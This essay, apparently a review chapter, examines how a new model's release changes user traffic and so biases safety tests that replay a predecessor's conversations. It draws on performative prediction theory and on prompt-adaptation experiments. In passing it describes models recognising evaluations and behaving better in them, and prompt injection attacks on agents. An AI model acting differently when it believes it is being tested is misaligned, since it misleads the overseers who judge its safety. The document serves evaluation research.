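# How the use of an AI model changes in response to the model, and what that does to tests built from past use

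## How recorded use becomes a test set, and how the model shapes it

While the public uses one version of a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, its developer is usually preparing the next. Before releasing the new version, the developer wants to know how it will behave, and above all how often it will do something harmful or dishonest. Many tests now check this by giving the new version real requests that people sent to the current one. But people decide what to ask a model partly based on what it can do, so a record of how they used one version may be a poor guide to how they will use the next.

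The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs a released model receives, with their relative frequencies, such as how many are requests for recipes, requests for bug fixes or attempts to extract something forbidden. *Traffic* means a released model's recorded conversations and, where the model works as an agent (running commands, editing files and calling other software over many steps), its recorded runs. The *predecessor* is the version whose traffic supplies the test set, and the *successor* is the later version that the developer tests on it.

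### From a log to a test

The simplest way to sample a log is at random, so that each kind of request appears about as often as it does in the log. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 sessions this way from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, a commercial agent for scientists. They gave nine models only the first message of each session, word for word, with any attached files. They then dropped every session that did not run to completion on all nine, which left 178. This ensured that every model's average covered the same tasks, even though several models had declined some requests on safety grounds. The rule is sensible for comparing the quality of scientific work, but in a safety test it would remove the requests on which models differ over whether to help.

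Agent runs take more work to turn into tests, because a request like "fix the failing test" can't be carried out without the files. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 110,170 sessions in which one organisation's employees used OpenClaw, an agent for software developers. Of these, 76,155 involved tools, and 281 became finished tasks. For each task, the researchers rebuilt the files and software as they stood at the start, rewrote the request so that it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. They removed tasks that required subjective judgment, and tasks that depended on private services or credentials were more likely to drop out.

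Losing that many sessions could easily distort the mix. Lv and colleagues checked for this using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions, from 0 bits when they are identical to 1 bit when they do not overlap. The divergence between the tool-using sessions and the final 281 tasks stayed below 0.05 for task type, number of user messages, number of tools available and number of tool calls. This is good evidence about those four properties, but not about properties nobody measured, such as how sensitive the material was.

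The grading method depends on whether a right answer exists. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) explains that staff at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trace finished code back to the request that produced it and use that code as the reference solution. Scientific requests rarely come with a reference, so Brueckner and colleagues used three language models as judges, with a written scoring guide. Safety graders are often language models too. Each receives a description of one kind of misbehaviour and labels every reply as showing it or not.

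In *replay*, the developer runs logged inputs from an old version of the model through its successor and grades the new outputs. The developer keeps a *prefix* of each conversation, which ends with the user message that the new model must answer, and discards the old model's reply and everything after it. If that message isn't the first in the conversation, the prefix still contains the old model's earlier replies.

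How the conversations in a test are sampled determines what its result can mean. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes two tests built from past conversations. The first uses difficult conversations in which OpenAI's existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. OpenAI states that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, and it used the same kind of set for the later GPT-5.6. For the second, OpenAI took a broadly representative sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and had GPT-5.4 generate a new final reply for each. From these replies, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies before any other safeguard acts. The difficult conversations can show whether a known problem has shrunk, but they don't directly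 give a violation rate for average traffic.

### Why developers test on real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives two advantages of testing on a random sample of real use. First, nobody has to guess in advance what might go wrong, as a writer of test questions must, and covering more situations only takes a larger sample, which uses computing time instead of staff time. Second, questions written with a particular failure in mind lean towards situations where that failure has already occurred, so they are a poor measure of how common it is in ordinary use.

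Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

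A forecast from traffic can also be publicly proved wrong, which is an advantage. After release, the developer can apply the same graders to the successor's own traffic and compare the forecast rate with the observed one.

Researchers outside the companies can also do some of this. Brueckner and colleagues trace the practice to two published collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each with around a million real conversations. Later projects selected hard questions from such logs, and the newest, such as Lv and colleagues' project, extend the idea to agents.

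The method cannot measure rare disasters. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests for such rare behaviour.

### Two reasons why the inputs change

Suppose a company releases a coding agent in November. It handles short fixes fairly well but does badly on anything large, so developers give it short fixes. In early January the company replaces it with a version that is reliable on short fixes, and within weeks developers are giving it whole migrations, such as moving a company's software from one database to another. People also return from holiday in early January and switch from weekend projects to work on large company systems, which they would have done even if the old version had stayed in place.

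The log shows a single jump in large tasks, but the jump has two causes. *Response shift* is a change in the deployment distribution caused by which model, or which model behaviour, the developer has deployed. *Background drift* is a change that would have happened whichever version was in use. A log alone is seldom enough to separate the two, because that requires comparing January as it happened with January as it would have been with the old agent still running.

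Drift can be large even when a new model is unlikely to be the cause. In its June 2026 Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal matters made up around 35% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

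Other changes are harder to classify as drift or response shift. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of the same index that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic attributes some of the fall to winter breaks, which is drift. It also notes that a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users, and the week it sampled coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The percentages don't show whether people signed up because they had heard that Claude had improved, which would make their arrival response shift, or because of unrelated publicity, which would make it drift.

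The coding agent example has a counterpart at Cursor. Jain writes that developers are asking agents to take on longer and more complex tasks, and that the company refreshes its test set every few months to keep up. Between the first version and the third, the typical problem roughly doubled in lines of code and in number of files. Cursor lists edits, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and bug fixes in version 3.0, while version 4.0 added long tasks that include investigations and managing running jobs. These changes probably reflect how developers have responded to better agents, but they measure that response only loosely, because Cursor's staff choose the problems and have good reason to choose harder ones as scores rise.

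In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative forecast of the economy would change the outcome it was meant to predict. Similarly, when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there and the road fills up. Data can change over time for many reasons, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a theory that isolates one of them, the effect of deploying the model.

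With language models, response shift has three sources. Users learn what a new version does well and badly, and change what they ask for and how they ask. Attackers look for the current version's weak points, which may differ from the previous version's. Developers rebuild the product around the model, adding tools or permissions that a weaker model could not have used, which changes the inputs the model receives. A product change that would have happened with the old model too counts as drift, not response shift.

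### Why newer data is not enough

Much of the interest in such tests comes from *transfer claims*, which are claims that behaviour trained or measured in one setting also holds in another that was not used for training. OpenAI makes one in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), where it reports that it built tests from failures observed during internal use of a model, and that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. That claim names both settings, but often readers have to supply the second themselves. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra gave safer answers than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when both faced difficult requests, some taken from real use and others written by human testers trying to provoke failures. The result covers only those requests, so anyone who concludes that Astra is also safer in the use it receives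 itself has added a transfer claim.

Developers usually guard against overestimating a model by testing it on *held-out data*, examples kept out of training so that the model cannot score well by having memorised them. How much this protects depends on where the examples come from. If the developer splits one collection in two, trains on the first part and tests on the second, the test items are new but of a kind the model has trained on. The GPT-5.4 card describes a similar case. OpenAI tested for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, using splits of the training data, and it says these tests do not represent the model's ability to generalise to new attacks.

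A *time-delayed test set* is stricter because it contains only data recorded after the model's training finished. No item can have leaked into training, and the set will include events and fashions that the training data lacks. However, it is not necessarily a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive.

Conversations recorded too late for a model to have trained on them can still reflect how users adapted to its predecessor. If training of the successor ends in May and the company releases it in July, conversations from June are new to the successor, but everyone who wrote them was talking to the predecessor. Some users had learned months earlier that the predecessor handled long tasks badly and had stopped asking for them, so those requests are missing from June's traffic however carefully the company samples it.

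Using only first messages, as Brueckner and colleagues did, removes the predecessor's own words from the test, but the test still reflects users' decisions about what to bring to it. A stable log does not settle the matter either. Lv and colleagues repeated their procedure on 11,638 tool-using sessions from a later period and found a comparable but not identical mix of requests, with divergences from the earlier period of at most about 0.04 bits. They compared two periods among one organisation's employees, and the comparison was not designed to show what a change of model does.

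Traffic recorded after July would be the right traffic. By then the company has already decided to release.

When does a result on the predecessor's traffic hold on the traffic the successor will attract? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new version of the coding agent wrongly deletes files in 1 of every 1,000 short fixes and 20 of every 1,000 migrations. If the old traffic was 95% short fixes and 5% migrations, a replay that measured both rates perfectly would predict 195 deletions in 100,000 tasks. If migrations grow to 30% of the work after release, the true figure is 670, even though the model is the same one the company tested. The change in the mix would have made no difference if the agent failed equally often on both kinds of task. If the old traffic had contained no migrations, the company could not have learned the higher rate from it.

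How often real releases resemble this example is an empirical question. Williams and colleagues made fairly good forecasts across several releases by replaying ChatGPT conversations, but they caution that these results are not evidence that the forecasts are robust to a step-change in what a model can do. OpenAI's long-running model was something like such a step. Internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company notes that tests intended for models with shorter runs may miss them.

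## A formal model of use that depends on the model

In the coding agent example, replay gave the successor's correct failure rate on each kind of task but the wrong total, because the mix of tasks came from use of the predecessor. *Performative prediction* is the theory of models whose deployment changes the distribution on which they are judged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in a 2020 paper of that name. They had in mind models that predict something about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, but the basic definitions also fit a model that answers requests.

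### From a model to its traffic

Perdomo and colleagues represent a model by θ, the list of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The *distribution map*, D, assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. For a language model, D(θ) is the deployment distribution that model θ would have. If people used every model the same way, D(θ) would be the same for every θ.

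A *loss* is a score for how badly a model does on one item. In a safety test, the loss can be 1 when a reply shows the misbehaviour and 0 when it does not. The *risk* is the average loss over a distribution, which with this scoring is the failure rate. Risk(φ, D(θ)) is then the failure rate of model φ on the traffic that model θ attracts. When the two models are the same, this is the failure rate that users experience, which Perdomo and colleagues call the *performative risk*.

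A replay measures Risk(new, D(old)), the successor's failure rate on the predecessor's traffic. The developer wants Risk(new, D(new)). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the two with an identity:

Risk(new, D(new)) = Risk(new, D(old)) + [Risk(new, D(new)) − Risk(new, D(old))]

This is true by arithmetic, but it shows where the error is. Replaying more old conversations improves the estimate of the first term but gives no information about the part in brackets.

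The identity also means that a model can reach a low failure rate in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them *learning*, which is doing well on the data as it stands, and *steering*, which is moving the data to where failures are rarer. A coding agent that is very bad at migrations steers its users away from them, which lowers its observed failure rate. A low rate after release is therefore weak evidence that the model would be safe on work its users have learned not to give it.

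### Stable and optimal models

When the data depends on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the traffic this model attracts. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower risk when each model is measured on the traffic it attracts itself.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable and an optimal model with a biased coin. A model forecasts tosses of two kinds of coin, one that favours heads and one that favours tails, and each forecast makes the outcome slightly more likely to go in the direction forecast. Suppose the first coin would land heads 70% of the time without this effect, and the forecast shifts that probability by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. The second coin is the mirror image. A stable model forecasts 75% for the first coin, which then lands heads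 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. It is overconfident on its own data but has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because its forecasts are further from 50% and so make the coins more predictable.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking stability takes only the data that one model attracts, whereas confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would do on the data it would attract itself. A developer who replays old traffic through several candidates and releases the one with the fewest failures has established neither property, because this procedure finds the candidate that would have been best if nobody changed how they used the model.

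Developers often respond to changing data by retraining on the latest batch, and much of the theory concerns whether this ever settles down. The answer depends on how strongly the data reacts. Perdomo and colleagues call the map *ε-sensitive* if, for every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − φ‖

‖θ − φ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters, and W is the *earth mover's distance* between the two distributions. If each distribution were a heap of earth, W would be the smallest average distance the earth would have to travel to turn one heap into the other. If every task took 10 minutes longer, W would be 10 minutes. Unlike W, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Lv and colleagues used to compare their test with its log, ignores how far apart two kinds of task are.

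The main theorem also needs two conditions on the loss. The loss must curve upwards in the parameters by at least γ, so that it has a single lowest point, and its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. If ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

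A one-parameter example shows why the limit matters. Suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts an outcome, the loss is the squared error, and deploying θ makes the outcome equal 1 + εθ. For this loss β and γ are equal, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. If ε is 0.5 and θ starts at 0, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, where the prediction equals the outcome. If ε is 1.5, retraining gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and ever larger numbers, because each correction moves the outcome by more than the correction itself. Perdomo and colleagues saw both patterns in a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people, in which loan applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small but did not settle when they were large.

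Convergence would make replay more reliable. If each version differs less from the last, sensitivity implies that its traffic differs less too, so old traffic becomes a better guide with every release. A developer who makes large changes between versions can't count on this.

### How far a replay can miss

Sensitivity also limits the bracket in the identity. Suppose the successor's loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs, a property called *L-Lipschitz*. By a standard theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the average of such a loss can differ between two distributions by at most L times the earth mover's distance between them. Sensitivity caps that distance at ε times the distance between the models. Putting the two steps together gives

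|Risk(new, D(new)) − Risk(new, D(old))| ≤ L × ε × ‖new − old‖

Perdomo and colleagues use this step to prove that, when the loss is bowl-shaped, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. The bound on the gap holds without that assumption.

In an invented example, one number, θ, describes how capable an agent is. Users bring it tasks with a mean length of 10 + 2θ minutes, and every task lengthens by the same amount when θ rises. The successor's failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each extra minute. If the predecessor has θ = 5 and the successor has θ = 10, the mean task grows from 20 minutes to 30. L is 0.1, ε is 2 and the models' θ values differ by 5, so replay can misestimate the successor's failure rate by at most 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1 percentage point. If the successor fails on 2% of the old tasks, it will fail on 3% of the new ones.

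The gap equals the bound here because every task moves in the same direction and failures rise in a straight line. Usually the gap would be smaller. The bound also limits only the size of the gap, not its direction. If a better model attracted beginners with easy requests, replay would make the successor look worse than it turned out to be.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects*, study the same gap for classifiers whose subjects can change their features in response. They prove upper bounds on the gap and lower bounds on the error a classifier must have on at least one of two populations, the original one and the one that has reacted to the classifier. When the lower bound is above zero, the developer can't find a model that is perfect on both.

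In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that a gap is unavoidable in one setting, which an upper bound alone cannot show. They hold the inputs fixed and let a deployed model's predictions shift the outcomes. For example, a forecast of default can lead a bank to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An analyst learns to predict outcomes from data collected under one deployed model, then applies what they learned under another. The extra error lies between two fixed multiples of the product of the squared strength of the effect and the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. For squared error, both multiples are 1, so the extra error equals that product. If outcomes move by half of any change in the prediction, and the two models' predictions differ by 0.2 throughout, the extra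 error is 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01. It is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models predict the same thing.

This lower bound does not carry over directly to replay, where the main worry is a change in the inputs, which need not alter the failure rate. But the reason that analysts can learn so little about the response from logs alone does carry over. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that when a deployed model always gives the same prediction for the same input, analysts cannot in general separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the input, because nobody with the same input received a different prediction. Some randomness in the predictions solves this if someone records them. A company that moves all its users to a new version on the same day has a similar difficulty, since the log contains no comparable people who kept the old one.

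### Earlier models and outside events

In the original theory, a model's traffic depends only on that model, not on the ones before it. But real users remember how earlier models performed. Someone who lost an afternoon to a failed migration in October may not try another in January, however good the new agent is.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution depend on both the current model and the previous distribution. In one of their examples, a fixed share of the data responds to the new model in each period and the rest stays the same. If that share is 70%, the mean task length in the agent example rises from 20 minutes to 27 in the first period after release and 29.1 in the second, and continues to approach 30 after that. In another example, some groups hear about a new model later than others. Retraining still converges,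 but under the stricter condition that ε/(1 − ε) is below γ/β. When β and γ are equal, this lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 1/2.

Traffic from the first week after a release still partly reflects the previous model, so a forecast can look accurate at first and get worse as users find out what has changed.

The original theory also leaves out background drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add it by treating the data at time t as a mixture:

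D_t(θ) = (1 − α) × D(θ) + α × P_t

P_t is the part that no model affects, and α is its share, which can also vary over time. With α fixed, the gap between a replay and the later observed rate is (1 − α) times the gap due to users' response, plus α times the change in the successor's failure rate as P_t moves. If half of the traffic never reacts, the 1-point gap in the example shrinks to half a point, and drift in P_t can then add to it or cancel it.

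Lee and Zrnic find that drift loosens the condition for retraining to work to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). When half of the data does not depend on the model, the other half can depend on it twice as strongly before the condition fails. They also find that if the data that does not depend on the model changes quickly, a model trained on the last batch is always out of date.

The mixture assumes that drift and response are separate, but in practice they may interact. For example, professionals who return from holiday in January are also the most likely to notice that an agent can now handle migrations, so the size of the response depends on the season.

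A release can also bring in people who were not in the log. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well findings about an app's existing users extend to all its potential users when both groups react to the app's predictions. In their worst case, the existing users behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The model would then seem accurate on the developer's sample but fail in the wider population.

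### Four failure rates

The *four-cell comparison* consists of the failure rates of the old and new models, each on the old model's traffic and on the new model's traffic. This comparison does not require any of the results above.

Suppose the old agent fails on 0.2% of short tasks and 2% of long ones. The new agent fails half as often on each, at 0.1% and 1%. Long tasks made up 10% of the old agent's traffic and make up 40% of the new agent's.

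| | Old traffic (10% long tasks) | New traffic (40% long tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.38% | 0.92% |
| New model | 0.19% | 0.46% |

Each entry is a weighted average. For the new model on new traffic, it is 60% of 0.1% plus 40% of 1%, or 0.46%.

Before release, the developer can fill in only the left-hand column. It correctly shows that the new model fails half as often as the old one on the same traffic, 0.19% compared with 0.38%. After release, the public sees the rate rise from 0.38% to 0.46%. A journalist comparing those two numbers might conclude that the new model is less safe, although it is safer on every kind of task. A developer who had promised that failures in real use would halve would also be wrong, because that promise is a transfer claim, which the replay supports only if the traffic stays the same.

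The observed rate rose by 0.08 percentage points. We can divide the rise between the model and its traffic by changing them one at a time. Changing the model first, while keeping the old traffic, lowers the rate by 0.19 points, from 0.38% to 0.19%. Then changing the traffic raises it by 0.27 points, to 0.46%.

Reversing the order gives different numbers. Changing the traffic first takes the old model from 0.38% to 0.92%, or +0.54, and changing the model then takes the rate down to 0.46%, or −0.46. Both pairs add up to +0.08, but they divide it differently because the better model lowers the rate more when there are more long tasks. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) gives the general form of this joint effect, which is the new model on new traffic, minus the two mixed cells, plus the old model on old traffic. Here that is 0.46 − 0.19 − 0.92 + 0.38 = −0.27. Each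 order counts the joint effect as part of whichever change comes second, so the two orders agree only when it is zero.

Ratios avoid the difficulty in this example. The new model multiplies the failure rate by 0.5 on either set of traffic, and the new traffic multiplies it by about 2.42 for either model. This works only because the new model improved by the same proportion on both kinds of task, which a real model is unlikely to do.

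Economists have had the same problem since the 1970s with the *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, a standard method for dividing a difference between two groups, such as a pay gap, into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics translate into outcomes. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the order can change the conclusion as well as the sizes of the two parts. They compared the death rates of men and women in 139 overlapping subsets of intensive care records. With ordinary linear regression, changing the order reversed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. The problem persisted with TabPFN, a large pretrained model and a more powerful method, which produced 76 reversals, 19 of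 them significant.

The same can happen to models. Suppose the old agent fails on 0.4% of short tasks and 1% of long ones, and the new agent on 0.1% and 2%. Switching to the new agent would lower the failure rate from 0.46% to 0.29% on the old traffic, but raise it from 0.64% to 0.86% on the new traffic. Here replay gets the direction of the change wrong, even though it measures every rate correctly.

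Averaging the two orders, as methods based on Shapley values do, would hide this. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both orders and see no general reason to prefer one. For a model release, though, the two orders measure different effects. The −0.19 is the effect the new version would have had if people had gone on working as before, which a replay can forecast. The −0.46 is its effect on the work people now bring, compared with giving that work to the old version. Designs that fill in the right-hand column have to wait for the new model's traffic or imitate it. The same arithmetic applies to experiments that separate the effect of a better model from the effect of the different prompts people write for it.

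The traffic part (+0.27) includes both response shift and any background drift, because the old and new traffic come from different months.

### Tasks with no past data

The developer could still have forecast 0.46% from old traffic alone. The replay shows that the new model fails on 0.1% of short tasks and 1% of long ones. A developer who guessed that long tasks would grow to 40% of traffic could have weighted the two rates by the new mix. This *reweighting* works if the developer predicts the mix correctly and the failure rate within each type of task stays the same.

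Now suppose that 10% of the new traffic is something nobody asked of the old agent, such as running a company's servers overnight, and that short and long tasks make up 60% and 30%. The known types contribute 0.36 points to the overall failure rate, and the new type contributes a tenth of its own failure rate. The overall rate is 0.46% if the agent fails on 1% of overnight runs, and 1.36% if it fails on 10%. We can't tell from old traffic which case holds. Reweighting doesn't help, because it weights each old conversation by its type's new share divided by its old share, and the old share of overnight runs is zero.

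Very rare types are nearly as bad. If 5 of 10,000 old conversations were overnight runs, each would need a weight of 200 for the five together to represent 10% of the new traffic. One failure among them would add 2 percentage points to the forecast failure rate.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, build their method around this limit. They studied prediction models trained in one setting and used in another. For example, a model that predicts whether someone has a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method attributes a drop in performance to three causes: difficult but familiar cases becoming more common, similar cases now having different outcomes, and the model doing badly on cases that were rare or absent before. They train a classifier to tell old inputs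 from new ones, and the inputs it can't confidently assign to either group form a shared region. They can compare outcomes before and after only within that region.

A developer could apply this method to two releases once it has logs from both. The second part would pick up changes that a count of task types misses, such as long tasks that haven't become any longer but now involve a company's live database. However, the method diagnoses a drop only after it has happened, and doesn't provide a failure rate for new tasks before release.

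The earth mover's distance between two distributions is defined even when they do not overlap, so the bound on the gap avoids this limit if the loss changes smoothly from one task to another. If failures rose smoothly with task length, for example, the rates on 20-minute and 30-minute tasks would help predict the rate on 40-minute ones. But running the company's servers may not resemble a longer bug fix in any way that helps predict failures.

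### Where the theory fits language models badly

The distance between two lists of parameters is a poor measure of how differently two language models behave. Rearranging the internal units of a neural network can change the list a great deal without changing any of its answers. A short round of extra training can make the model refuse a whole class of requests, even though the list changes only slightly. If the successor has a different number of parameters, the distance isn't defined.

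*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures the distance between models by their predictions instead, because people react to what a model outputs. This also addresses a second problem, which is that the theorem on retraining requires a loss that is bowl-shaped in the parameters, and a neural network's loss isn't. Many common losses are bowl-shaped in the predictions, and the paper proves that under this weaker requirement retraining can converge for neural networks too. However, the proof needs a stricter measure of how much the data moves. That measure is finite only if every kind of input that occurs under one model can also occur under the other, so the result doesn't cover the overnight runs.

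For language models, the useful distance between two models would probably measure differences in the abilities and habits that users notice. There is no agreed scale for that distance, or for the distance between two requests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), a study that trained 81 models on a total of 4.68 million prompts, notes that shift is hard to define or measure in such large collections of prompts. A model's loss also may not change smoothly with the request. Adding "and then delete the originals" makes a request only a few words longer but could change the loss a lot.

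The most serious difficulty is that the developer doesn't know the map. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much the developer knows about it, from cases where the developer can simulate people's reactions to cases where the only way to learn a model's effect is to deploy it. New language models are mostly cases of the second kind. Past releases help somewhat, since each provides one pair of models and one pair of logs. If traffic has changed little over five releases, it is reasonable to expect little change at a similar sixth. But those releases can't establish that ε holds for every pair of models, as it must, because some pairs are much further apart than any the developer has released.

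The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for producing numbers. One thing to measure is how steeply failures rise with the kinds of change that users might make, which a developer can test before release by varying the tasks. The other is how much users will actually change their use, which depends on people.

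## How users reword their requests when the model changes

When a model changes, people can word the same request differently. They may add detail because the new model can use it, or leave detail out because the new model can infer it. A test that replays old requests misses both changes, because people worded those requests for the previous model.

### A randomised experiment with image models

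The cleanest way to measure this effect is to assign people to models at random and have everyone work in the same weeks. Then neither drift nor a difference between the two groups can explain a consistent difference in how they write. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments of this kind. The 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts (requests to a model) for DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, or its successor DALL-E 3, without knowing which one they had.

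In the first experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. In the second, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Participants had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic pay. Participants knew that the models kept no memory of earlier prompts.

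The researchers used a neural network called CLIP to score each image's similarity to the target, then averaged the scores over ten images per prompt. Logos had no target, so a language model made nearly 21 million comparisons between pairs of them, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into a score for each logo.

They then ran the prompts written for each model through the other one. For the pictures, this happened several weeks after the experiment, so they also regenerated the original images in case the hosted models had changed in the meantime. With Q for average quality, and "old prompts" for those written by people using the old model, they split the gain from the upgrade as follows:

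Total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The first bracket is the *model effect*, and the second is the *prompting effect*. Replaying old prompts measures only the first. This is the four-cell comparison with quality in place of failures, changing the model first and then the inputs.

| | Picture matching | Logo design |
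|---|---|---|
| Total gain (different scales) | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model effect | 51% | 93% |
| Prompting effect | 48% | 7% |
| Extra length of prompts for the new model | 24% | 25% |

A developer who replayed old prompts through DALL-E 3 would have predicted nearly all of the improvement in logos, but only about half of the improvement in picture matching. The estimate of half is imprecise, since the prompting effect's p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 90% of the total gain. For logos, the prompting effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

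In both tasks, DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts about a quarter longer, with the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added description rather than padding. The extra description helped more in the task with a fixed target than in the logo task, probably because matching a target takes precision, while many different logos can satisfy the same brief. A developer therefore can't tell how wrong a replay will be by measuring only how much the wording has changed.

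Here too, the share of the gain attributed to adaptation depends on whether we change the model or the prompts first. In the picture task, giving DALL-E 2 the prompts written for DALL-E 3 changed its score by only 0.0020, which is indistinguishable from zero. If we change the prompts first, adaptation accounts for at most about an eighth of the gain, because the new wording helped only when the model could act on it. Attributing half the gain to adaptation correctly describes what a replay of old prompts would miss, but it doesn't mean that better prompts would have improved the old model.

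### Automatic rewriting

Companies can also reword requests on their users' behalf. By default, the version of DALL-E 3 that OpenAI offered to software developers passed each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it, usually with more detail, before the image model received it. A third group of participants used DALL-E 3 in this form without knowing about the rewriting. (For the main DALL-E 3 group, the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not stop it entirely.)

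When users tried to reproduce a target picture, automatic rewriting of their prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (confidence interval 40% to 76%). The rewritten prompts often contained details irrelevant to that task. In logo design, rewriting made no significant difference. Software that embellishes prompts is therefore not a general substitute for users learning which prompts work.

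When a system rewrites prompts before they reach the model, the log may hold what the user typed, what the rewriting step produced, or both. If the successor will receive rewritten prompts, replaying the users' own words tests it on text it won't receive in use.

### From image models to language models

The experiments show that people with no training, who are not told which model they have, change their wording within 25 minutes, and that this change can improve the results about as much as the upgrade itself. The finding does not depend on the output being an image.

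The size of the effect is harder to generalize. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* notes that it covers a single upgrade, a short period and models without memory. A chatbot's user can correct a poor answer with a follow-up message, which may make the first message matter less. The study also measured picture quality, so its results are weak evidence about whether new wording makes harmful or dishonest replies more or less common.

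Some evidence on language models comes from companies that have to move a product from one model to another. Their prompts are fixed instructions written by a programmer, not messages from users, but the same question arises of whether old wording suits a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku carried over surprisingly well to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and that neither manual nor automatic adaptation produced a clearly better one. Some automatically adapted prompts reduced errors on the basic test set by making the model answer "I don't know" more often, but accuracy fell on a second test set.

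*Prompt Migration* (2025) argues instead that prompts need adapting to each new model, because the prompting guides that developers publish change from one version to the next. The guides are good evidence that models respond differently to the same wording, but they don't show how much worse the results are for a user who ignores them.

Rewording may be large enough to change a score without being large enough to change which model looks better. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a condition for this. Li compares a replay, in which both models answer the same prompts, with a live trial, in which users get one model or the other at random and write whatever they like. The two methods are certain to favour the same model if

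difference found by replay ≥ share of prompts that change type × range of the new model's success rates across types

In an invented example, the new model's success rate on replayed prompts is 4 percentage points higher than the old model's, and it varies by at most 30 points between styles of wording. If 10% of prompts change style, rewording can move the result by at most 3 points, so the new model will also win the live trial. If 20% change style, the limit is 6 points, and the old model could win. A developer can use past releases to estimate the share of prompts that will change style, but only after sorting prompts into styles. Li warns that broad categories make this share look too small because they hide changes within each category.

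### Habits that settle until a new model arrives

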